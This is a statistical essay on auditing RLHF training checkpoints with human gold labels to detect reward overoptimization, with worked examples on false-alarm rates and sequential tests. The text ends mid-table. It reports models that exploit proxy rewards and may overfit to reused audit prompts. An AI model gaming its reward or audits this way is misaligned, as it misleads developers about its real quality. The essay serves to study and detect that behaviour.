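# Detecting proxy–gold drift across training checkpoints with sequential tests and change-point methods

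## Proxy rewards, gold labels and periodic audits

Proxy–gold drift is a widening gap, as an AI model trains, between the automatic score that training pushes up and the quality that careful graders find in the model's outputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. To catch the drift, a developer can save copies of the model during training, have people grade a small sample of outputs from each copy, and track the grades over time. Factories have inspected samples from the production line in much the same way for a century, and their statistical methods also apply here.

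### How the training loop works

RLHF has three stages, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lay out before turning to newer methods. The developer begins by fine-tuning a language model on prompts paired with good answers. Next the model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains another network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

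P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. At each step the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the language model's weights slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The updated model then answers the next batch. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the starting model.

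The proxy reward is the score this loop maximises. It stands in for a gold label, the trusted grade a careful human or, in simulations, a stronger model gives an output. The loop uses a proxy because people cannot grade outputs as fast as training requires. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against AI judges that compare two answers at a time. Each step used 192 prompts with two answers each, and the judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 384 verdicts a step, or about 177,000 over the 460 steps they charted. Human grades are also noisy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

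The proxy reward becomes less reliable during training because the reward model learns from one collection of answers, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model away from answers of that kind. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect. It sorts the responses produced during training by whether they contain any token that the reward model's training data did not support, and compares each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy picked the same winner as the gold model 75.91% of the time when all tokens were supported, but 58.10% of the time when any were not, where chance would give 50%. The share of responses with unsupported tokens rose as training continued.

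None of this appears in the training logs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a run that looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. Detecting the decline requires gold labels, which are too expensive to collect at every step. The practical compromise is to collect them at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at given training steps. An audit consists of gold-labelling a random sample of one checkpoint's outputs.

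### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Because this scoring needed no human labels, they could plot full curves of the gold score as optimization increased.

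For the horizontal axis they used KL distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model π from its starting point π₀:

KL = average over π's outputs y of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is measured in nats, is zero for an unchanged model, and grows as the model comes to favour outputs that the original would rarely have produced. The LessWrong discussion *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the choice of this measure mostly to custom, since earlier work had measured optimization that way.

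They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; its KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With d for the square root of KL distance, the gold score R followed

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

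where α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Larger proxies had smaller β. The best-of-n formula passed a real test, since Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve follows from setting its slope to zero:

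dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1, and d = exp(α/β − 1)

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this point is a maximum. The peak height is β times the value of d at the peak. The gold score returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times the value of d at the peak.

Gao and colleagues published their coefficients as plots, so take round illustrative values, α = 0.45 and β = 0.15. The peak lies at d = exp(3 − 1) ≈ 7.4, a KL distance of about 55 nats, and its height is 0.15 × 7.4 ≈ 1.11. Gold scores here are in standard deviations, with the starting model at zero. Without a KL penalty, KL distance in their runs grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, which means that d grew roughly in a straight line. If d rises by 0.5 per checkpoint, the run goes like this:

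| Checkpoint | d | KL distance (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 56 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 156 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 225 | 0.66 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 306 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 400 | 0.01 |

(The first row deserves the least trust, because the formula has an infinite slope at zero and cannot hold there.)

The early part of the decline, when stopping would save the most, is also the hardest for an auditor to detect because the gold score curve is flat near its peak. Between checkpoints 15 and 20, the gold score falls by only 0.06 while the KL distance nearly doubles. Between checkpoints 30 and 35, the gold score falls by 0.30.

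### What later work changed

The 2022 curves describe one family of models and one gold model, but later studies have repeatedly found the same hump. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models. Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard. The formula with the logarithm fitted those win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so there is little reason to treat the exact form as a law.

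If a developer could predict where the gold score peaks, they could stop there. Gao and colleagues offered some hope of this, since their coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, but they found no such clean pattern for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one, in which the best achievable gain in gold score, given M comparisons and a KL budget of K, grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The derivation models answers as random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the expected best of those draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The paper's tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that five-hundredfold range, the best achievable gain under this rule rises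 by about 40%.

So collecting more preference data raises the ceiling very slowly, and the KL budget should grow no faster than log M. This is a useful guide to scale, but I would not use it to choose a stopping point for a reinforcement-learning run, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of answers already drawn, and left policy training for later. The 2022 experiments had already shown that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain.

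Accuracy on a fixed test set is no better a guide, because a more accurate proxy can still produce a worse final model. Raychev and colleagues compared an off-the-shelf AI judge, which agreed with their gold judge on about 60% of test pairs, with a trained judge that agreed on about 83%. The story-writing model that learned from the trained judge reached a much higher peak, a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale used for chess players. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the model that learned from the off-the-shelf judge. The gold judge is itself a network trained on Reddit votes, so these ratings don't directly measure human taste.

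Developers can also try to prevent overoptimization, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models and optimized either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a small KL penalty added, the decline disappeared in their setup. Dai and colleagues used similar ensembles of four and still saw overoptimization, which they attributed to all the members making the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses. A developer who adopts such a method therefore still needs gold labels to check whether it works in their own setup.

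### Forty checkpoints, a hundred labels each

From here on, we use the example of a 2,000-step training run with 40 checkpoints, 50 steps apart. At each checkpoint, graders compare 100 randomly chosen outputs with fixed reference answers, without knowing which is which. This requires 4,000 labels over the whole run. A win for the model counts as 1 and a loss as 0. In a healthy run, the model wins 60% of the time.

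Write n for the number of labels per checkpoint and σ for the standard deviation of a single label. For a label that is 1 with probability 0.60, σ = √(0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.49, or about 0.5. The standard error of an audit, meaning the typical distance between its average and the checkpoint's true win rate, is

σ / √n ≈ 0.5 / √100 = 0.05

An audit of a healthy checkpoint will therefore often come out at 0.55 or 0.65 through the luck of the sample.

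Suppose that harmful drift sets in and the true win rate falls by c = 0.01 per checkpoint (a straight line, which is simpler than the humped curve above). Audits of two neighbouring checkpoints have independent errors, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07, seven times the fall. The later, worse checkpoint will get the higher audit score about two times in five. For a fall of 0.01 between two neighbouring checkpoints to equal two standard errors, graders would have to label about 19,200 outputs at each. The AI judges in the story-writing runs happened to give 19,200 verdicts every 50 steps.

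Disagreement among graders also makes drift harder to detect. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the noise rate Coste and colleagues simulated, a true fall of 0.02 appears in the audits as only 0.01.

Pooling the audits still reveals the drift. Ten checkpoints together supply 1,000 labels. If the decline runs through 20 checkpoints, the average of the last ten is 0.10 below the average of the first ten, with a standard error of about 0.022, so the drop is easy to detect. But by then training has continued for about 1,000 steps since the decline began. A useful method has to raise the alarm sooner without causing false alarms in healthy runs.

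A good detection method raises few false alarms and detects harmful drift quickly. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no harmful drift has occurred. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of checkpoints before a false alarm in a healthy run. With an ARL of 400, a false alarm interrupts roughly one in ten healthy 40-checkpoint runs. Detection delay is the number of checkpoints, or training steps, between the onset of harmful drift and the alarm. A stricter threshold increases both the ARL and the delay. More labels per checkpoint can shorten the delay at the same ARL.

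The delay matters because training continues in the meantime. In the illustrative run tabulated above, if checkpoints are 50 steps apart, an alarm six checkpoints after the peak comes 300 steps late, and by then the KL distance has grown from 55 nats to about 108. The central question for any auditing scheme is how much optimization past the peak happens before the alarm.

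## What counts as drift in a run that is meant to change

Engineers developed change-point methods for processes that are supposed to stay the same. In the standard setting, measurements scatter around a fixed mean until some unknown moment, when the mean jumps and stays at its new value. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) uses this setting as its main example.

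The scores in a training run have no fixed mean, because training is meant to improve the model. The gold score of a healthy run should rise, and the gap between proxy and gold often widens from the first step. Before choosing a statistical test, an auditor has to decide which number to watch and which changes in it count as harm.

### Why a healthy gap can widen

Suppose that the proxy score of an output equals its gold score plus independent noise. Training towards high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues showed that if both parts follow bell curves, the expected gain in gold score is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

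gold gain / proxy gain = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, each 2-point gain in the proxy score brings a 1-point gain in the gold score and widens the gap by 1 point. The model therefore keeps improving while the gap grows. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It cannot explain the humped curves on its own, because under these assumptions the gold score never turns down.

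The size of an early gap between proxy and gold scores is also a poor predictor of how a run will end. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n sampling for the same gold gain, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Some runs keep a steady gap between proxy and gold scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so a chart of that gap with a constant baseline would fit the textbook setting well. But the run was short, and its two scores shared a natural scale, which most proxy and gold scores do not.

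### What to measure

The gap between proxy and gold scores is the most obvious quantity to monitor, but also the hardest to define. Reward models learn only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every proxy score doesn't change what the model learns, but it adds 5 to the gap. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged zero, then rescaled them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) expressed proxy and gold scores in standard deviations over one shared set of reference outputs. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) suggests also reporting how far the gap has moved from its starting value, and always giving the two scores separately.

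Elo ratings from different judges have the same problem. Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate set of ratings for each judge, so subtracting a gold rating from a proxy rating is meaningless. In the 40-checkpoint example, the simplest common scale is the win rate. The proxy can judge the same 100 comparisons as the graders. If it prefers the model's answer in 70 and the graders prefer it in 60, the gap is 0.10.

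An auditor can avoid the scaling problem by watching the gold score alone. A win rate against a fixed reference answer works well as the gold score because it gives graders the same point of comparison at every checkpoint. Raychev and colleagues used a popular human-written story as the reference for each prompt. However, a win rate saturates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small fall in quality lowers the win rate in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current win rate. That product is 0.24 at p = 0.60 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Label noise also shrinks as p approaches 1, but not enough to compensate, so detecting the same fall in quality takes about five times as many labels at 0.95 as at 0.60. The reference answer should therefore be good enough to win often.

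The slope of the gold score, or its change per checkpoint, is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it is noisier. A straight line fitted to ten audits, each with a standard error of 0.05, has a slope with a standard error of 0.05 × √(12/990) ≈ 0.0055, so even a fall of 0.01 per checkpoint is less than two standard errors from zero.

One can also compare the slope of gold with the slope of the proxy. Wang and colleagues define a capture index as

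1 − (change in gold) / (change in proxy)

The index is 0 when the whole proxy gain is real, 1 when none of it is, and above 1 when quality falls as the proxy rises. They computed it only after the proxy had risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable for small gains. With 100 labels per audit, if the proxy's win rate rises by 0.10 between two audits, the index has a standard error of about 0.07/0.10 = 0.7, which covers most of the range from 0 to 1.

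### Agreement between rankings

The remaining candidate is how often proxy and gold rank two outputs the same way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree. Since accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide, the pairs for an audit should come from the current checkpoint. Graders then choose between two answers to each prompt, which requires extra labels if they are already comparing answers with a reference.

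Agreement between proxy and gold is an attractive measure because it might give an early warning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) subtracts the average score for each prompt from the scores of its outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, if these differences correlate positively between proxy and gold, further training on the proxy should raise the gold score. The correlation would then fall towards zero before the gold score peaks. Raw scores are less reliable for this purpose, since one scorer may give higher scores to entire groups of outputs.

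*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes per checkpoint in four simulated environments. The correlation was lower after training than early on, but it was still high, and it was negative in only one environment. The agents exploited the proxy anyway, so a positive correlation across typical behaviour evidently does not guarantee that the behaviour with the highest proxy reward is good.

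Agreement can also fall without harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved in a simplified setting that some proxy errors have almost no effect on training and others speed it up. For example, training can settle for a long time on a mediocre answer that the model produces much more often than the best one. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score steers the model away from it, even though the low score reduces ranking accuracy.

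Agreement between proxy and gold can also fall for a purely statistical reason. Suppose the proxy equals gold plus normally distributed noise, and the gold scores of a model's answers to one prompt vary as much as the noise does. Proxy and gold then agree on which of two answers is better 75% of the time. If training makes the answers more alike, so that the spread of their gold scores halves, agreement drops to about 65% even though the proxy's errors are no larger than before. I would therefore use agreement to help explain an alarm, but not to trigger one.

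### Three events in one run

"The start of harmful drift" can mean the point where the gold score passes its peak, where the gap between proxy and gold exceeds some tolerance, or where the slope of gold against proxy changes. These points can be far apart in a run.

In the illustrative run tabulated earlier, the gold score was d(0.45 − 0.15 log d), where d is the square root of KL distance and rises by 0.5 per checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it eventually rose roughly linearly with d, so we can set it to 0.45d here. The gap between proxy and gold is then 0.15 d log d, and the slope of gold against proxy is (0.30 − 0.15 log d) / 0.45.

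| Definition of onset | Checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of each new proxy gain is real | 6 |
| The gap exceeds one standard deviation of gold | 9 |
| The gold score passes its peak | 15 |
| The gold score falls below the starting model's | about 40 |

The last row corresponds to the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which requires the true reward to fall below that of the starting policy. An alarm at checkpoint 12 would be six checkpoints late under the first definition in the table, three late under the second, and false under the other two. A reported detection delay therefore means little without a definition of onset, and experimenters have used different ones.

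The slope declines smoothly from the beginning of this run, and the thresholds of a third and one standard deviation are arbitrary. The peak is a better choice of onset because training past it makes the model worse. It also fits Wahi's definition of overoptimization, in which proxy performance rises from one step to the next while true performance falls.

### Four test cases

A quantity is suitable for an alarm if it changes when, and only when, the model gets worse. The table shows how each candidate would behave in four situations, ignoring sampling noise.

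| Situation | Gap | Gold score or win rate | Gold slope per checkpoint | Gold slope against proxy | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold plateaus while proxy rises | Widens | Flat | Zero | Falls to zero | Probably falls |
| Both fall | May not change | Falls | Negative | Stays positive | May not change |
| Proxy scale shifts by a constant | Jumps | No change | No change | Wrong across the shift | No change |
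| Gap widens while gold improves | Widens | Rises | Positive | Positive, perhaps shrinking | May fall |

Wang and colleagues observed a plateau when they trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps and scored them with two larger reward models as gold. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, with no significant drop. The capture index, measured from the start of training, rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Almost all the proxy gain after the plateau began was spurious, but the index reacted slowly because it also included the earlier, real gains. The researchers attributed the plateau to the KL penalty, and loosening the penalty produced a larger fall in the gold score.

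Whether to call a plateau harmful depends on the purpose of the audit. The model is no worse on average, but continued training wastes compute, and an average can hide failures on particular prompts. A developer who wants to stop at the plateau needs a test for lack of improvement, and that test will also stop runs that are still improving slowly.

The gap is a poor alarm when both scores fall, perhaps because of a bug or an unstable learning rate. If proxy and gold each drop by 0.10, the gap does not change, and the ratio of the two changes is 1, as it would be in a perfectly healthy run. The proxy score takes no extra work to monitor, and a fall in it should prompt an immediate investigation.

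Replacing the reward model halfway through a run, or changing how the training code normalises rewards, can cause a harmless shift in the proxy's scale. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it still ranks every output correctly. Multiplying the proxy's scores can also change the capture index when the model hasn't changed. If gold gains 0.8 points for every proxy point, doubling the proxy's scale raises the index from 0.2 to 0.6. Using the proxy's win rate instead of its raw score removes the effects of both added constants and multiplied scores, provided the proxy scores the model's answers and the reference answers on the same scale.

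The gap between proxy and gold is unsuitable as the main alarm because regressional Goodhart ordinarily widens it during training, even while gold is rising. If the auditor wants to know whether the model has become worse, the gold win rate is the right measure in all four cases. The gap and the agreement rate are still worth recording because they help show whether the proxy caused a fall in the gold win rate.

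### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis describes a healthy run, and the alarm rule controls how often such a run triggers an alarm. "The win rate is at least 0.60" allows the model to improve, and a one-sided test detects only falls below that level. "The win rate is always 0.60" would be a poor choice because an improvement would contradict it. But a model could climb to 0.70 and slide back to 0.62 without contradicting the "at least 0.60" hypothesis.

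An auditor could instead require the win rate to stay within some tolerance of its best level so far. But the highest of several noisy audits overstates that level. Among ten audits of a constant win rate, each with a standard error of 0.05, the highest is on average 0.08 above the true rate, so a stable run appears to have declined. For this reason, Wang and colleagues smoothed the gold curve before measuring its fall from the peak.

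Earlier healthy runs can supply an expected path. Gandy and Kvaløy describe charts that predict each measurement by regression and monitor the difference between the prediction and the observed value. For a training run, the predictors might be the training step, the KL distance or the difficulty of the prompts. The method becomes less reliable the more the new run differs from the earlier ones.

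In the 40-checkpoint example, the null hypothesis is that the win rate is at least 0.60, and harmful drift is a lasting fall below 0.60. Tests for harmful rather than benign shifts can also include a tolerance in the null, so that a trivial fall does not count as harmful.

### Healthy checkpoints also differ

The fall has to last because the win rate also varies between checkpoints in a healthy run. Each update changes the weights, so a model can be slightly worse at one checkpoint and slightly better at the next without any trend. Labelling more outputs does not remove this variation, because the model's true win rate has changed.

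In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define the noise of an ordinary language-model benchmark as the standard deviation of its score over the last checkpoints of a single training run, divided by the average score. To see whether this measure captured other sources of randomness, they trained ten models of 1 billion parameters with different random starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between those models (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

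Noise differed greatly between benchmarks. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the relative noise was 0.003 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 0.024 on the GSM8K maths problems and 0.037 on the HumanEval programming problems. Larger tests were not reliably less noisy. AutoBencher, with about 33,000 machine-written questions, varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint than a 300-question sample of an easier science test.

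Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, found similar magnitudes while training a small Hindi model. On most of their ten benchmarks, scores changed by less than 0.01 on average between successive checkpoints. If the scores only scattered around a constant level, their standard deviation would be below about 0.009. Some benchmarks improved steadily, but scores on a movie-review test tended to fall during training, and the researchers dropped that test from their evaluation suite.

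All these figures come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, with fixed questions and automatic marking. They suggest a plausible size for the variation in an RLHF audit and no more than that. Let ω be the standard deviation of the true win rate between healthy checkpoints, and take ω = 0.02. Relative to a win rate of 0.60 this is 0.033, between the GSM8K and HumanEval figures. If label noise and checkpoint noise are independent, their variances add:

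variance of an audit mean = σ²/n + ω²

With σ = 0.5, the two parts are equal when n = σ²/ω² = 0.25/0.0004 = 625 labels.

| Labels per checkpoint | Standard deviation from labels | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 625 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Quadrupling the labels from 625 to 2,500 lowers the total standard deviation by only about a fifth. Spreading the same 2,500 labels over more checkpoints would help more, unless neighbouring checkpoints fluctuate together.

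Ignoring ω matters most when the auditor collects many labels. Suppose an alarm sounds when a single audit falls three standard deviations below 0.60, and the auditor calculates the standard deviation from label noise alone. The intended false-alarm rate is 0.00135 per audit. The true rate is about twice that with 100 labels and more than twelve times that with 625.

Heineman and colleagues found that about 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the noise level to within 20% on most benchmarks. Estimating ω from audits of 100 labels is harder because the labels add a lot of noise. The variance of such audits should be 0.0029, of which only 0.0004 comes from the checkpoints. An estimate of the total variance from 20 audits has a standard error of about 0.0009, more than twice the checkpoint variance. A better plan is to have an AI judge score several thousand outputs at each of 20 healthy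 checkpoints, then use a few large human audits to check that human ratings vary between checkpoints by a similar amount.

### Scoring the same prompts each time

Some prompts are much easier than others, so part of the noise in an audit comes from which prompts were sampled. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the model answered each training question eight times, and for 57% of the questions it got all eight right or all eight wrong. If every audit uses the same prompts, this noise largely cancels when an auditor compares two checkpoints.

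Let ρ be the correlation between the labels that one prompt receives at two checkpoints. The label noise in the difference between two audits then has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.5 and 100 labels, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.071 to 0.050, the same reduction as doubling the number of labels, but checkpoint noise remains. Wang and colleagues used such a design, with the same 500 prompts every 10 steps, and compared results prompt by prompt to test the drop from the gold peak.

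The same correlation makes the level of the series less certain. Ten audits of 100 fresh prompts each give an average win rate with a label standard error of 0.016. If all ten use the same 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.037, because an unlucky choice of prompts affects every audit alike. Most of that error cancels when the baseline comes from the same prompts, but if the baseline is a figure of 0.60 from other prompts, the error looks like a permanent shift and will eventually trigger an alarm. Methods that assume independent audits also need adjusting.

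Reusing audit prompts can also lead to overfitting. If the prompts get into the training data, the model may improve only on them. Even if they don't, a developer who keeps adjusting the run in response to the audits will gradually favour settings that suit those 100 prompts. The risk is greater when audit results enter the reward. Wang and colleagues tried this with audits that checked outputs above a known threshold, and found a small excess of outputs just below it, though the comparison with random audits was not statistically conclusive. A sensible compromise is to keep half the prompts fixed and draw the other half fresh at each checkpoint. If the model improves on the fixed half but not on the fresh half, the auditor should suspect overfitting.

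### A baseline from a handful of audits

So far we have assumed that the healthy win rate is known to be 0.60. In practice the auditor has to estimate it, and any error in the estimate affects every later comparison. Five audits of 100 labels each give a baseline with a standard error of 0.054/√5 ≈ 0.024, which is more than two checkpoints of drift at 0.01 per checkpoint.

With the correct standard deviation of 0.054, the rule that raises an alarm when an audit falls three standard deviations below the baseline gives a false alarm once in about 740 audits on average if the baseline is perfect. If the baseline estimate is one standard error too high, false alarms come once in about 190 audits, and if it is one standard error too low, once in about 3,500. Over the remaining 35 checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm is 17% with the high estimate and 1% with the low one. These average 9%, about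 twice the 4.6% for a perfect baseline. Estimation error therefore makes a false alarm more likely over those checkpoints, even though the average of 190 and 3,500 is well above 740.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, where estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even as the average run length increases. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that a smaller baseline sample made a false alarm by any given time more likely on charts that monitor variance. For a run of 40 checkpoints, the probability of a false alarm before the run ends is a more useful target than the average run length.

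Gandy and Kvaløy simulated the problem for CUSUM, a chart that adds up evidence of a change over successive measurements. They set its threshold for an average run length of 100. Only about half of the charts reached that length, and with 50 baseline measurements, more than a fifth had an average run length below 50. They propose resampling the baseline data many times to see how far the estimates vary, then raising the threshold until 90% of charts would meet the target. In their simulations, this delayed real alarms only slightly.

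Results for short production runs look milder. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that 25 baseline samples gave false-alarm run lengths of roughly 24 to 31 inspections, against a target of 30. But few developers can set aside 25 healthy audits as a baseline in a run of 40 checkpoints.

The model is usually still improving during the first few audits of a run, so using them as the baseline also makes the estimate too low and hides part of a later fall. Healthy audits from earlier runs with a similar set-up make a better baseline, and they should cover several checkpoints. With ω = 0.02, spending 1,000 labels on one checkpoint gives a baseline with a standard error of 0.025, while spreading them evenly over ten checkpoints gives 0.017.

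## Why testing at every checkpoint raises false alarms

A 5% significance test raises a false alarm in one healthy audit out of twenty. An auditor who tests all 40 checkpoints this way should therefore expect two false alarms in a healthy run. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

This assumes that each test uses only the 100 labels from its own checkpoint. The auditor could also pool all the labels collected so far and test the running average. The chance of a false alarm then grows more slowly, because successive averages share most of their data. The averages after 39 and 40 audits have a correlation of √(39/40), or about 0.99.

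Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Ludbrook reprints their results for normally distributed data in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003). The row for 40 looks is interpolated, and the last column comes from the formula above.

| Number of 5% tests | False-alarm chance, accumulating data | False-alarm chance, fresh data each time |
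|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64% |
| 40 | about 30% | 87% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |

Armitage and his co-authors tested after every observation, but their figures also hold for a test after every 100 labels, because the false-positive rate depends only on the ratios between the sample sizes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school experiment with a test after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and found a false-positive rate of 37.6%, almost the same as the 37.4% in the table.

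The tests in the table are two-sided, so an auditor who ignores improvements would see roughly half as many false alarms on accumulating data. But the false alarm rate keeps rising with more looks, by about five percentage points from 10 looks to 20 and by about the same amount from 50 to 100. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection is certain in most ordinary settings.

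### Two kinds of peeking

Peeking can happen within an audit or between audits. Graders can stop labelling a checkpoint as soon as the result looks clear. The model stays the same during the audit, and only the estimate of its win rate changes. The developer can also decide after each audit whether to continue training, in which case both the model and the estimate change before the next audit.

Peeking within an audit causes a smaller but not negligible error. Ludbrook also gives the 1969 figures for win/loss data, which show that testing after every label up to 100 produces a false positive 22.7% of the time. This is lower than the 37.4% for normal data partly because the first few labels can never be significant. Even five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 6.25% against a win rate of one half.

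Recent papers on sequential evaluation of language models mostly address this first kind of peeking. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) checks the results after each batch of examples and adjusts the significance threshold for the number of checks. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs intervals for one model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and these intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) stops testing when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough, which removed between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in nine test settings and changed the scores by 0.006 on average.

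Such savings are unlikely in a small human audit. The target in Pilditch's experiments was a 97% interval no more than 0.05 wide, which takes about 1,800 independent labels at a win rate of 0.60. Arviv and colleagues used batches of 100 examples, which is the size of a whole audit in the 40-checkpoint example.

Suppose that graders in that example stop after 50 labels if the model has won 25 or fewer. At a healthy checkpoint this happens about one time in ten, so the rule saves an average of 5 labels out of 100. But it also lowers the average recorded win rate by 0.006, because a bad first half is no longer averaged with an ordinary second half. The saving isn't worthwhile for an auditor looking for falls of 0.01 per checkpoint, since the error is more than half that size.

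Correcting for peeks within each audit doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating across audits. With 40 audits, each using fresh labels and a valid 5% test, 87% of healthy runs will have at least one false alarm. Arviv and colleagues note that comparing many models requires a further correction, which they leave out for simplicity.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by 40, allowing each audit a false-alarm chance of 0.125%. This is almost the same as the three-standard-deviation rule from the previous section, so an audit raises an alarm only if its measured win rate is below 0.44. This threshold catches a collapse but rarely detects a small, lasting fall. If the true win rate dropped to 0.57 and stayed there, each audit would have about a 1 in 150 chance of raising an alarm.

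### Waiting for several declines in a row

Many developers would rather look at the curve than calculate a threshold. A common informal rule is to stop when the score has fallen k times in a row. For small k, this rule often raises false alarms, even though one bad audit is never enough to trigger it.

Suppose that there is no drift and that the audit scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Two declines in a row mean that three scores came out in strictly decreasing order. Three different numbers can appear in 3! = 6 orders, all equally likely, so this happens at any given point one time in six. In general, k declines require k + 1 scores in decreasing order, with probability

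1 / (k + 1)!

After one decline, the chance that the next score is lower still is only one in three, because a score that has just fallen is probably already low. The chance of two declines in a row is therefore one in six, rather than the one in four that independent coin flips would give.

A false alarm is much more likely somewhere in a 40-checkpoint run than in any one set of three successive scores, because the run contains 38 such sets. The last column below comes from counting the orderings of 40 scores in which no three successive scores decline.

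| Declines in a row | Chance at a given point | Chance somewhere in 40 healthy audits |
|---|---|---|
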